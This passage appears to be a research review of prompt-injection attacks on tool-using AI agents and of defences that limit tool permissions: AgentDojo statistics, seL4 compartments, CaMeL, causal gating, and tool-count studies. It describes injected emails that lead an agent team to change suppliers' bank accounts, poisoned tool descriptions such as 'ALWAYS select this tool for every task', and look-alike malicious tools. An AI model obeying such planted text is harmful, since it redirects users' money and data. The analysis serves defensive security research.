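The overall figure of 55.4% gives every trial the same weight, so Workspace, with 560 of the 949 trials, counts for more than the other three suites together. Giving each suite the same weight produces a very different result:

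(96.2 + 88.9 + 82.1 + 32.5) / 4 = 74.9%

Both averages are correct. The first is the chance that an attack succeeds in a trial picked at random from the whole benchmark, and the second is the chance if one picks a suite at random and then a trial at random within it. But neither is very useful to a company that runs a banking agent, because most of the trials don't involve banking.

The overall figure can also change when researchers add or remove cases. AgentDojo's first version had 240 Workspace cases because it had 6 attacker goals there instead of 14. With 240 cases and the same 32.5% success rate in Workspace, Qwen3-235B's overall figure would be 67%. Without Workspace, which Ma and colleagues leave out of AutoDojo, it would be 88%. The same model and style of attack can therefore produce an overall figure of 55%, 67%, 75% or 88%.

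Papers average their results in different ways. Lee and colleagues weight each trial equally, while Li and colleagues weight each AgentDyn suite equally. The choice hardly matters for AgentDyn because its suites are almost the same size. GPT-4o's success rate is 37.8% when weighted by suite and 38.9% when weighted by trial.

A success rate also doesn't measure whether the user would notice the attack. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each agent's final answer revealed the injected action. For Qwen3-235B, the attack succeeded without being revealed in 36% of all trials, or about two thirds of the successful ones. Two different attacks on Llama 3.3 each succeeded about 32% of the time, but one succeeded without being revealed in 24% of trials and the other in less than 3%. Damage may be easier to repair when the answer reveals the attack, but the agent may already have sent money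 before the user reads it.

### Why the spread does not prove a tool effect

Workspace's lower attack success rate may be due to the types of tool it has, but the suites differ in too many other ways to tell. The number of tools doesn't explain the gap. Travel has more tools than Workspace and a higher rate (82%), but in AgentDyn, GPT-4o did worst in the suite with the fewest tools: the attack success rate was 70% in Daily Life (27 tools), 25% in Shopping (39) and 19% in GitHub (34).

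The attackers' goals differ between Workspace and Slack. One goal in Workspace is to email a security code to a stranger, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeed when the goal is obviously sensitive. One goal in Slack is just to send a colleague a link. Attackers in Slack also control a large part of the text that the tools return, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this may explain why attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time there. Attacks also worked best when the injection came at the end of a tool's output.

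The users' requests also differ, and Ma and colleagues sorted them by how much they leave open. Some specify everything, such as a change to a stated address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as a request to pay a bill. The most open requests leave even the action to outside text, such as a request to do everything on a web page's to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 43% of the time when the request specified everything, 64% when it left the details open and 88% when it left the action open. The last figure rests on only 24 cases, but the attack also succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash as requests became more open. None of the Slack requests specifies everything, while 13 of the 20 Travel requests do.

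The pattern doesn't hold in AgentDyn's Daily Life suite, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time for all three kinds of request. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent makes similar tool calls there whatever the user asks, so it encounters hostile text about equally often.

Lee and colleagues attribute the low Workspace scores to long tasks that involve many tools, which give the agent more chances to skip the injection. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In AgentDyn, GPT-4o's attack success rate was highest for tasks of around six steps and lower for shorter and longer ones, so the rate does not simply fall as tasks get longer.

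Some agents may also be bad at the work. Ma and colleagues left out Workspace because, in early runs, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 53% of cases, which they attribute to the suite's long documents. Lack of ability probably isn't the main explanation for Qwen3-235B. Without an attack, it failed only 10 of the 97 user tasks, so it solved at least 30 of the 40 in Workspace.

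To isolate the effect of tools, researchers would have to keep the user's request, the injected text and the attacker's goal the same, and change only which tools the agent can call. A comparison between suites changes all four at once.

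## What happens when the model is fixed and its permitted tools change?

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports an experiment close to this one. Alhindi kept the model (GPT-4o-mini), the prompt, the user's requests and the attacks the same, and changed only the functions that the operating system let the agent call.

seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. It has only about 10,000 lines of code, and for some configurations there are machine-checked proofs that the code meets its specification. Programs running on it can act only through capabilities like the ones Hardy proposed for the compiler.

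Alhindi moved the agent's loop into a sealed compartment, left AgentDojo's simulated bank, chat workspace and scoring outside, and gave each AgentDojo function its own channel out of the compartment. When the model outputs a function call, the agent calls the matching channel. If the compartment holds the capability for that channel, a go-between issues a signed ticket and AgentDojo runs the function once. Otherwise the kernel blocks the call, regardless of the model's output.

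The compartment held a channel for every function in one setup and, in the other, only for the functions the user's task needed, which Alhindi took from AgentDojo's reference solutions. The model read the descriptions of all the functions in both setups, so it couldn't tell from its prompt which calls would work. Alhindi ran each of the 249 attack cases in the Banking and Slack suites three times, for 747 runs per setup.

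| | Every function permitted | Only the task's functions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on the model | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Successful attacks by a script in the model's place | 248 of 249 | 67 of 249 (27%) |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Attacks succeeded 52% of the time in ordinary AgentDojo, without seL4, so moving the agent into the compartment made little difference by itself. The permissions did make a difference, because the kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that GPT-4o-mini made to functions it wasn't allowed to use.

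Of the 358 attacks that worked with every function permitted, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for instance because the model ignored the injection that time. The remaining 35 worked again, and 17 attacks that had failed before now worked.

### A limit that does not depend on the model

The 7% figure depends on how readily GPT-4o-mini obeys the injection and on how the attacker words it. To remove both factors, Alhindi replaced the model with a script. The script does the user's task, and as soon as the injected text appears, it makes every call the attacker's goal requires. With only the task's functions permitted, the attack succeeded in 46 of 144 Banking cases and 21 of 105 Slack cases.

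In the formula for the chance of harm, the script sets the chance of obeying to 1, so the result depends only on whether the needed functions are callable. No model can obey more often than the script, so even perfect wording from an attacker or a switch to a more vulnerable model couldn't raise the number of successful cases above 67.

This holds only if the scripted attacks are competent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar test on 609 AgentDojo cases, in which the attacker's call is inserted right after the agent's first legitimate one. Some of those attacks failed even with no defence, because the agent had not yet fetched the data that the call needed. Alhindi's script doesn't have this problem, since it succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available. A cleverer attacker might still reach the same goal by using the permitted functions in a way that the script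 doesn't include.

The limit also shows how much the model contributed. If all of GPT-4o-mini's 52 successes came from the 67 cases that the permissions left open, it carried out 52 of 201 possible attacks, or 26%. The other 74% failed because the model did not follow the injection or did not complete the attacker's task. Some of those attacks could succeed with a better-worded injection.

With a newer model, the same experiment might have found no effect. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard "important message" attack against GPT-5.2 in 20 cases with no defence. The injected text reached the model every time, but the model never obeyed it. Restricting the model's tools could not have lowered a success rate of zero, but it would still have limited what a stronger attack could do, and the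 script measures that limit for any model.

### Who decides what a task needs?

Alhindi's permissions are a best case because they are based on reference solutions, which nobody has for a real user's request. Alhindi notes that a developer who must grant functions before knowing the task would probably grant more of them, and more attacks would succeed.

One alternative is to let a model choose the tools. AgentDojo includes a defence called the tool filter, in which the model reads the user's request and lists the tools it needs before it sees any outside text. The agent can then use only those tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter works well because many user tasks, such as summarizing emails, require only reading, while the attacker's goal requires writing or sending.

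Shavit later re-scored the published logs on 76 of the 97 tasks. The filter lowered the attack success rate from 45.7% to 6.5% (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 9.3%), and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, up from 67.1%. This is better evidence than Alhindi's that least privilege can work in practice, since the model had no access to the right answers. But the test used only one well-known attack text, and the filter relies on the tools' descriptions, which an attacker may have written.

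A model can also leave out a tool that the task turns out to need. Shavit had GPT-5.2 write a short plan for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, then checked logged runs of GPT-4o against the plans. Blocking every tool outside the plan would have cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 9.6%, counting the first call that did harm. It would also have blocked 16.2% of the legitimate tasks. (These estimates assume that an agent gives up after a blocked call. A real one might find another way to do the task, or the attack.)

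Many of the false alarms came from harmless lookups. When Shavit let through every tool that only reads the user's own data, the share of blocked tasks fell to 8.8%, and the attack success rate at the harmful step stayed at 9.6%. Exempting the tool that fetches web pages was unsafe because that tool can leak data. In a stricter version of the system, also exempting it raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%.

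Alhindi reports "no significant cost in tasks done", but that is weak evidence that the cost is small. Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell from 68% to 58%. The p-value was 0.267, so a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the permissions had no effect. A sign test, the method Alhindi used for the attack results, gives that p-value if nine tasks went worse and four went better. The test had only 37 tasks, too few to confirm or rule out a ten-point loss. The drop from 46% to 43% under attack is more reassuring because it rests on 249 cases, although restricting the tools may also have allowed the agent to complete some tasks that an attack would otherwise have disrupted.

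Debenedetti and colleagues describe three situations in which the tool filter fails. The agent may be unable to choose its tools in advance because the result of one tool call determines what it must do next. A user may also give the agent several tasks in one conversation, so an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until the agent has the right tool. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack.

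The last figure is lower than the 27% in Alhindi's script test because it covers all four suites, while Alhindi's test covers only Banking and Slack. If both counts use the same criterion, about 107 of the 629 cases are open to attack in this way. Banking and Slack account for 67 of them, which leaves roughly 40 of the 380 cases in Workspace and Travel, or 11%. Alhindi's two suites are therefore harder than average for this kind of defence.

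### Hiding a tool and blocking a tool

The tool filter leaves tools out of the prompt, whereas Alhindi's kernel leaves them in but blocks calls to them. Blocking calls is a cleaner experiment because removing a tool from the prompt changes both what the agent can do and what the model reads.

An injection can supply the name of a tool that the prompt doesn't mention, so hiding a tool does not disable it in a product whose harness runs any call with a valid name. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that therefore has separate controls for which tools are registered and visible to the model and for whether a particular call may run. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that does both from one list. It shows each caller only the tools that the caller's groups may use, and it recomputes the list at every call instead of trusting the tool name that the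 model sends.

Alhindi notes that blocking tools without hiding them has a drawback too, since a task can fail when the model tries to call a function it can see but can't use. This may explain part of the ten-point drop, whereas the tool filter, which hides the tools, caused no measurable drop. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

Neither method helps if a remaining tool can do the same thing. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorted one coding agent's tools into ten classes by their effects, such as writing files or using the network. It then applied a deny-list, which bars the agent from using certain tools. The agent could still produce the effects of five of the ten classes through its shell, a tool that runs any command. A tool that starts a second agent with the original tools defeats a deny-list in the same way. Banking and Slack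 have only narrow functions, such as one for sending money, so Alhindi's 67 cases are no guide to an agent with a shell.

### When every agent is safe but the team is not

Companies also divide work among several agents, each with a few tools. Alhindi built a team of five accounts agents on the seL4 microkernel. One agent reads suppliers' emails, and another checks the invoices against the firm's records. A third approves payments, and a fourth makes them. A coordinator assigns the work and keeps the bank's list of payees. Each agent satisfies Meta's Rule of Two by itself.

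The agents pass text to one another, though, both directly and through a shared ledger. Alhindi wrote a program that reads the system's list of capabilities and memory links before the system starts, and traces where text can travel. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, and that agent can change something or send something out. In the accounts team, four of the five agents met that condition.

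To test the prediction, Alhindi sent the team an email with a genuine invoice from a supplier's usual address. The email announced a new bank account and contained a note asking any AI assistant to update the supplier's account before approving the invoice. The user then asked the coordinator to process the mailbox. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, which has no tool for reading email. In 7 runs the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of those it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money because the invoices had been approved with the old account details. However, the next payment would have gone to the account now on the list.

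Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple parser that contains no model and returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 runs of the new team, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The result comes from one team, one email and one model, and the remedy works only if the team needs a few fixed fields, since a parser can't do tasks such as summarizing a customer's complaint. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's exposure to hostile text depends on the tools of every agent that can pass text to it.

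### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Alhindi fixed each agent's permissions at the start, whereas *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes changing them at every step. Its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, requires a short formal description of each tool, covering what information it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. Tools that only read are low risk. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium risk, and tools that send, delete or pay are high risk. The "attack surface" at each step is the number of medium- and high-risk tools the model can see.

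At each step the harness looks for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the user's goal, where

cost = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The developer chooses λ to set how strongly the harness avoids risk. The harness then shows the model the next tool in the sequence if that tool is low risk or already authorized. Otherwise, it shows a tool that can obtain the missing authorization. If no tool can obtain it, the harness shows no risky tool and requests outside help.

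Suppose a user asks the agent to write and send a reply to an email. The model first has access to only the search tool, then to the tools for reading the email and drafting an answer. The sending tool appears after the harness records that the recipient is confirmed. If the user asks only for a summary, the sending tool never appears.

Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 mock tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looks useful before the agent is authorized to use it. They ran each of those 80 tasks with three differently worded injections, for 240 attack trials. The agent in the main test was a simple program that always called the attacker's tool whenever that tool was visible.

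| What the agent can see | Average attack surface | Unauthorized risky tools shown per task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Every tool whose inputs are available | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest path | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% |

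The agent completed every ordinary task in all five setups. With λ at 0.5, gating still stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 89% of the tasks because the harness kept selecting short routes through dangerous tools and then withholding those tools.

The attack surface, measured as the average number of visible risky tools, is a poor guide to risk. Keyword matching removed 90% of these tools but stopped no attacks. Gating left an average of 0.18 visible, close to the shortest-path method's 0.20, but its attack success rate was zero, compared with 25% for the shortest-path method. An attack needs a particular tool at a particular moment, and the average doesn't show whether that tool is available then.

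The zero follows from the test's design, because the agent can call only visible tools and the harness hides the attacker's tool until it is authorized. A higher number would have meant a bug in the software. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the claim is "near-deterministic" and that they wrote the tasks, the risk ratings and the injections themselves. The more informative finding is that this strict rule did not stop the agent from doing legitimate work on these tasks.

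Iyer and Babu also repeated the attack trials with seven real models, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's small Nova 2 Lite. None of the models called the attacker's tool with gating, but every model called it in exactly 25% of trials with the shortest-path method. They present this uniformity as evidence that only visibility matters.

A likelier explanation is that the models had no choice. Where the software supported it, the harness required them to select a tool at every step. The shortest-path method comes from an earlier paper, *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), whose experiments showed the model exactly one tool per step. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the shortest path includes the dangerous tool. If the model had to select a tool and that was the only one available, it would call it in those 20 tasks, or 25%, however well it resisted injection.

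The published results fit this explanation. For each of the seven models, the attacker's tool was visible in 25% of trials and the model called it in 25%, so no model ever declined. Models' real resistance varies far more than that. Letting the models decline to call a tool and running the 20 tasks without any injection would show whether the explanation is right. If the models still called the dangerous tool without an injection, the 25% would have nothing to do with prompt injection. Until someone runs both tests, we can't use the figure to judge how easily the seven models can be fooled.

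Gating also depends on preventing injected text from recording authorizations. When Iyer and Babu let the injected text record one, the attack success rate rose from zero to 25%. Their method therefore allows only trusted tools to record authorizations. But in their test setup, the tool for reading email counts as trusted, and running it is enough to confirm a recipient or approve a deletion. They assume that the tool relies on verified details of the message, not on its text. In a real mailbox, a stranger's email is a weak basis for either decision.

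### What removing tools cannot stop

About half of the attacks that still succeeded in Alhindi's restricted setup used the function for sending money. The agent needed that function to pay the user's bill, and the capability didn't restrict who could receive the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels of least privilege, including which tools an agent has, whether the current step requires one, and which recipient, amount or file the agent passes to it. Removing tools addresses the first level, but a payment to the wrong person is a failure at the last.

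An attack may succeed without making the agent call any extra tools. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation, and a hotel whose listing contains an instruction to always recommend it. The agent gives bad advice even though it calls only the tools it should.

A harness can restrict the values an agent passes to its tools as well as the tools themselves. When Shavit also checked recipients, files and dates against the user's request, the estimated attack success rate fell from 9.6% to 4.3%. But the check works only for values in the request, and in 61% of the planned steps the request contained none that it could use. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number may be in the bill rather than the request.

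CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tracks where values such as an account number come from. It uses two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. The first reads only the user's request and writes a program. To pay a bill, the program might open the file, extract the account number and the amount, and send the money. The second model reads the file and returns the two values, but it can't call tools. An instruction in the bill to send the user's mailbox has no effect, because the program has no step that does this.

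An attacker can still change the account number. CaMeL therefore records each value's origin and checks every tool call against a policy before running it. The policy can forbid payments to an account number that came from an untrusted file. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL judges each call separately, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data by origin. It hides a tool's result from the planning model by storing it in a variable when showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential.

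A policy against untrusted account numbers also blocks genuine bills. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much larger loss when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's Banking suite with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They compared CaMeL with their own system, Randori, running each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks and then running the attacks.

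| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

Some of the CaMeL attack runs did not finish, so the totals differ. The policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Writing the program before reading the file had already stopped most attacks. Garby and colleagues counted 47 of the 144 Banking cases in which the program's own tools could have been enough for the attack, close to the 46 in which Alhindi's script succeeded. Even in those cases, CaMeL without policies resisted 279 of 282 attacks. The injected text could not add a payment to the program, so an attack had to change a value in an existing payment.

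The Slack suite gave a similar result. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks there without any policies. With policies, it completed only 7 of 21 tasks, according to Garby and colleagues. The 105 attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, however, and an attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on changing values, which the policies are meant to guard against. Planning in advance can also prevent an agent from completing its tasks, and CaMeL failed every task in AgentDyn.

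CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL never marks the variable as depending on the balance. The program can then reveal that the user is rich by sending an email. Randori closes such gaps, and Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound.

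Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies because its planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data before reading any. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program can allow the account number to come from that file. Without such approvals, MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 of 48 tasks instead of 31.

Both successful attacks on Randori came from the same case. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. With approvals turned off, Randori blocked the attack but also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file.

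## Does the number of tools matter?

The permissions Alhindi tested stopped most attacks. But the model saw the same number of tools in both setups, so the result doesn't show that an agent with fewer tools is safer. Cutting the number of tools may achieve nothing by itself, as Iyer and Babu found with keyword matching.

The number of tools is hard to study because other things usually change with it. According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, two thirds of MCP tools are for software development, which often involves running code, so a larger set may well include more powerful tools. Tool definitions also lengthen the prompt. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* that the definitions of 120 networking tools took up over 166,000 tokens in some models, or about 1,400 per tool. Agents with more tools may also get longer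 tasks, with more steps at which they can read hostile text. The number of theft paths rises too, often faster than the number of tools.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *OSWorld-MCP*, which tested agents that operate a computer. They grouped tasks by how many tools would help with them, and the tasks with the largest number of useful tools were harder. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy was much lower on those tasks when it had tools, but it was also lower when it could use only the mouse and keyboard. AgentDojo's low attack success rate in Workspace is difficult to interpret for the same reason.

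### Two, three and four servers

The most direct test comes from Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*. Their benchmark has 245 tasks that use real MCP servers, each with one attack. About three quarters of the attacks come from a server, for instance through a poisoned tool description. The rest enter through the user's input or the software that runs the agent. For this test, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 on the financial analysis tasks with two, three and four servers:

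| Servers | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 of 53 | 43.40% | 31–57% | 24.53% |
| 3 | 24 of 53 | 45.28% | 33–59% | 28.30% |
| 4 | 25 of 53 | 47.17% | 34–60% | 30.19% |

Zong and colleagues published only percentages for this test, but these match exactly 23, 24 and 25 successful attacks across the benchmark's 53 financial tasks. Each extra server therefore came with one more successful attack. The researchers conclude that adding servers improves performance but increases the security risk.

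The data are too weak to support the second half of that conclusion. The attack success rate was 3.8 percentage points higher with four servers than with two, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +23 points. This interval treats the two runs as separate samples, although both used the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but the difference still wouldn't be statistically significant. Even if two attacks succeeded only with four servers and none succeeded only with two, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.5. Researchers would need about 2,700 independent cases for each number of servers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.8 points.

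Other changes to the setup had effects at least as large. When Zong and colleagues varied the maximum number of steps, 25 attacks succeeded with a limit of 10 steps and 24 with a limit of 20 or 30. In the benchmark's main results, 29 of the 53 financial attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, more than with any number of servers in the table. The researchers also don't specify which servers they added or how many tools each one had, so even a clear increase could have come from one dangerous tool.

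Going from one MCP server to two may matter more than going from two to four, because a second server can let an attack spread between servers, while a third may only duplicate that route. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports a 61.3% success rate for such attacks, compared with 19.7% for agents connected to their tools without MCP. The experiment compared ways of connecting tools, not numbers of servers, but its results are still a reason to look for a threshold instead of a steady rise.

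*Beyond Plain MCP* (November 2026) reports a pilot with a much smaller set of tools, in which a Qwen model faced 108 attack runs per setup across six tasks. Attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs when the agent called tools in the usual way and 9.3% when it wrote code to call them, a difference that could be due to chance. None succeeded when the agent saw only about 2.4 tools on average, mainly because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing. This result is therefore not evidence that a short tool list makes a model more resistant.

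The safety of a short list also depends on how its tools are chosen. In a separate test, *Beyond Plain MCP* put one malicious tool in the catalogue and had a language model select tools for each of 39 tasks. The model selected the malicious tool all 39 times when its description contained "ALWAYS select this tool for every task", but never selected it with either of two gentler descriptions.

### When extra tools get in the attacker's way

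Some attacks work only if the agent picks the attacker's tool over the others, and every extra tool is another competitor. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, studied an attack of this type on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. They tuned one version of the attack on an agent with three tools and another on agents with larger sets, then tried both on agents with 4 to 20 tools. The percentages they report correspond to six trials each:

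| Tools the agent had | Attack tuned on 3 tools | Attack tuned on larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 6 (66.67%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 5 | 4 of 6 (66.67%) | 5 of 6 (83.33%) |
| 8 | 2 of 6 (33.33%) | 4 of 6 (66.67%) |
| 20 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 4 of 6 (66.67%) |

The right-hand column suggests that the attacks in the middle column failed against 20 tools because the attacker had prepared for the wrong inventory, not because having 20 tools protects the agent. An attacker who can install the same product can often find out roughly how many tools it has. With so few trials, though, the gap between 0 of 6 and 4 of 6 could be chance (p = 0.06 by Fisher's exact test). It is also unclear whether the better-prepared attack really gets weaker as tools are added, because its successes fell only from six to four.

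*ContextLeak* (2026) describes a malicious tool that steals information from the agent's prompt, such as the list of its other tools. The attack gradually became less effective as harmless tools were added, but it still worked fairly well with many. Its developers had trained it on agents with three to five harmless tools, so it too was not trained for larger sets. More tools also competed with the malicious one. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, which gives credit only for exact tool names, because a longer list is harder to copy without a mistake.

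This kind of competition offers less protection against an ordinary injection. If a hostile email tells an assistant to forward the mailbox, the attacker doesn't need the assistant to prefer an unfamiliar tool, because it already has a familiar one for sending email.

Which tools an attacker controls can matter more than how many tools there are. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports a test in which researchers poisoned the four most important and most frequently used tools in AgentDojo and added a poisoned imitation of the tool the attack targeted. The attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose significantly. This is to be expected, because an agent is more likely to call tools it needs often.

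A tool's name can matter too. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examined a benchmark in which the attacker's tools had threatening names. Replacing those names with neutral ones, and changing nothing else, raised the attack success rate from 36.67% to 48.34% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.85% to 34.06% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both increases are more than three times the one Zong and colleagues found between two servers and four. If an experiment adds tools without controlling their names, researchers could easily mistake an effect of the names for an effect of the number of tools.

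### Hostile text that arrives late

An agent with more tools may take more steps, so it also matters when in a task the hostile text appears. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, wrote 20 scenarios, each with a sequence of three tools that would complete the user's task. Rashidi then put an injection in the output at one position in the sequence and ran GPT-4o-mini once per scenario for each position:

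| Position of the injection | Successful attacks | Trials that got that far | Success rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 | 57% |
| 3 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 1 | 0% |

Most of the fall from 60% to 0% happened because the agent finished the task before it reached the hostile text. In one scenario, the user asked which meetings were scheduled for the week. The agent looked at the calendar and answered, so it never opened the contact list that contained the injection. No task needed more than three tools, so the agent could reach positions 4 and 5 only by making unnecessary calls.

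The success rate also fell among the trials that got far enough, which might mean that the model resists injections better once well into a task. But the later rows have seven trials or fewer, and they cover different tasks from the first row. Finding and summarizing a file, for example, takes at least two calls, so file tasks account for most of the successes at position 2. Rashidi also counted tool calls to judge whether a trial got far enough, which is only approximate. In one of the two successes at position 3, the agent had skipped ahead and called the poisoned tool first.

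Raising the maximum number of steps from five to seven had almost no effect, because the agent stopped when it had an answer. Exposure therefore depended on how many steps the agent actually took, which an added tool could increase or reduce. A research tool may lead the agent to open more untrusted documents, while a tool that answers the question in one call may save it from reading several.

No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position, partly because it used its tools less. With the injection at position 1, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials and so never saw the hostile text. Only the other 11 trials, in which it called at least one tool and did not do what the attacker wanted, are evidence of resistance.

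### What too many tools do to ordinary work

Agents perform worse when they have many tools. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, Li, Song and colleagues found that a model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time when it had 15 to choose from and 78.2% when it had 640. In their tests on cloud tools, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the number of tools grew.

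Jia and colleagues normally showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the tools relevant to the application it was using. When they showed it all 158 tools instead, the share of tasks it completed fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. The share it completed while also deciding correctly whether to use a tool fell from 16.8% to 11.6%. The model still did better with all 158 tools than with only the mouse and keyboard, when it completed 7.4% of the tasks.

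*PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance agents, includes irrelevant tools on purpose. Removing them raised the share of completed tasks by 12.4 percentage points. One typical mistake was to call a tool for loading weather data whenever a request mentioned "environmental conditions".

A mistake like that gives the user a bad answer from the weather tool, but the agent isn't obeying an attacker. To steal a file, an attacker needs the agent to open that file and send it to a particular address, which a confused agent is unlikely to do by accident. It may even fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's.

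Overload can therefore lower the attack success rate without making the model any more resistant. Suppose a model follows half of the injections it reads and reads one whenever it calls a tool. If it calls no tool in 8% of cases, the attack success rate is 0.92 × 0.5 = 46%. If that share rises to 19%, the rate falls to 0.81 × 0.5, or about 41%, but the model still follows half of the injections it reads, and the user gets less work done. (The 8% and 19% come from the cloud study, and the 50% is invented.)

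When an attacker's tool imitates a legitimate one, choosing the wrong tool is enough for the attack to succeed. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones succeeded against Qwen3-235B in 22% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 78%. A large inventory could help this type of attacker if it makes similar tools harder to tell apart, even when the model never follows a hostile instruction.

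### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of tools while holding everything else fixed. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) comes close. It places one attacker's tool beside one legitimate tool and tests all twelve combinations of name, description and input schema for the attacker's tool. It then varies the number of attacker's tools. But every tool it adds is hostile, whereas most tools that a company adds to an agent are not.

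A better test would add harmless tools of different types. Suppose the user asks an agent to summarize a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email a private file to a stranger. Every version of the agent has a web reader, a file reader and an email tool, so the attack is always possible. The researchers then add any combination of three groups:

- 20 inert tools, such as unit converters.
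- 20 untrusted-input tools, such as readers for forums and customer reviews. These return clean text, so the attack stays the same.
- 20 outward-action tools, such as ones for posting messages or deleting files.

Each group of tools can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of the agent. A ninth version has no extra tools, but its prompt includes neutral text of the same length as one group's definitions. The tools should have neutral names and equally long definitions. They should be listed in random order, because just shuffling the tools raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 20.5% to 22.7% in *OSWorld-MCP*. For every run, the researchers would record whether the agent read the hostile text, whether it attempted the attacker's calls and whether it completed the user's task.

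| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Inert tools and neutral text have the same effect | The length of the prompt matters, not the number of tools |
| Inert tools have a larger effect than neutral text | The number of tools matters in itself |
| Outward-action tools raise the attack success rate and inert tools don't | The type of tool matters. The attack was already possible, so the model must be carrying it out more often |
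| Untrusted-input tools raise it although they return clean text | Their presence changes how the model treats outside text, or how often it opens the hostile page |
| The attack success rate and the share of completed tasks fall together | The agent is overloaded, not more resistant |
| Nothing changes | For this model and attack, a score from a small inventory also applies to a larger one |

In a second round, the researchers could move the injection into one of the added readers to measure how often an extra source exposes the agent to hostile text it would otherwise never open. They should also let the attacker retune the attack for each version. Without retuning, a lower success rate with 60 extra tools might have the same cause as the zero in *SEAL*.

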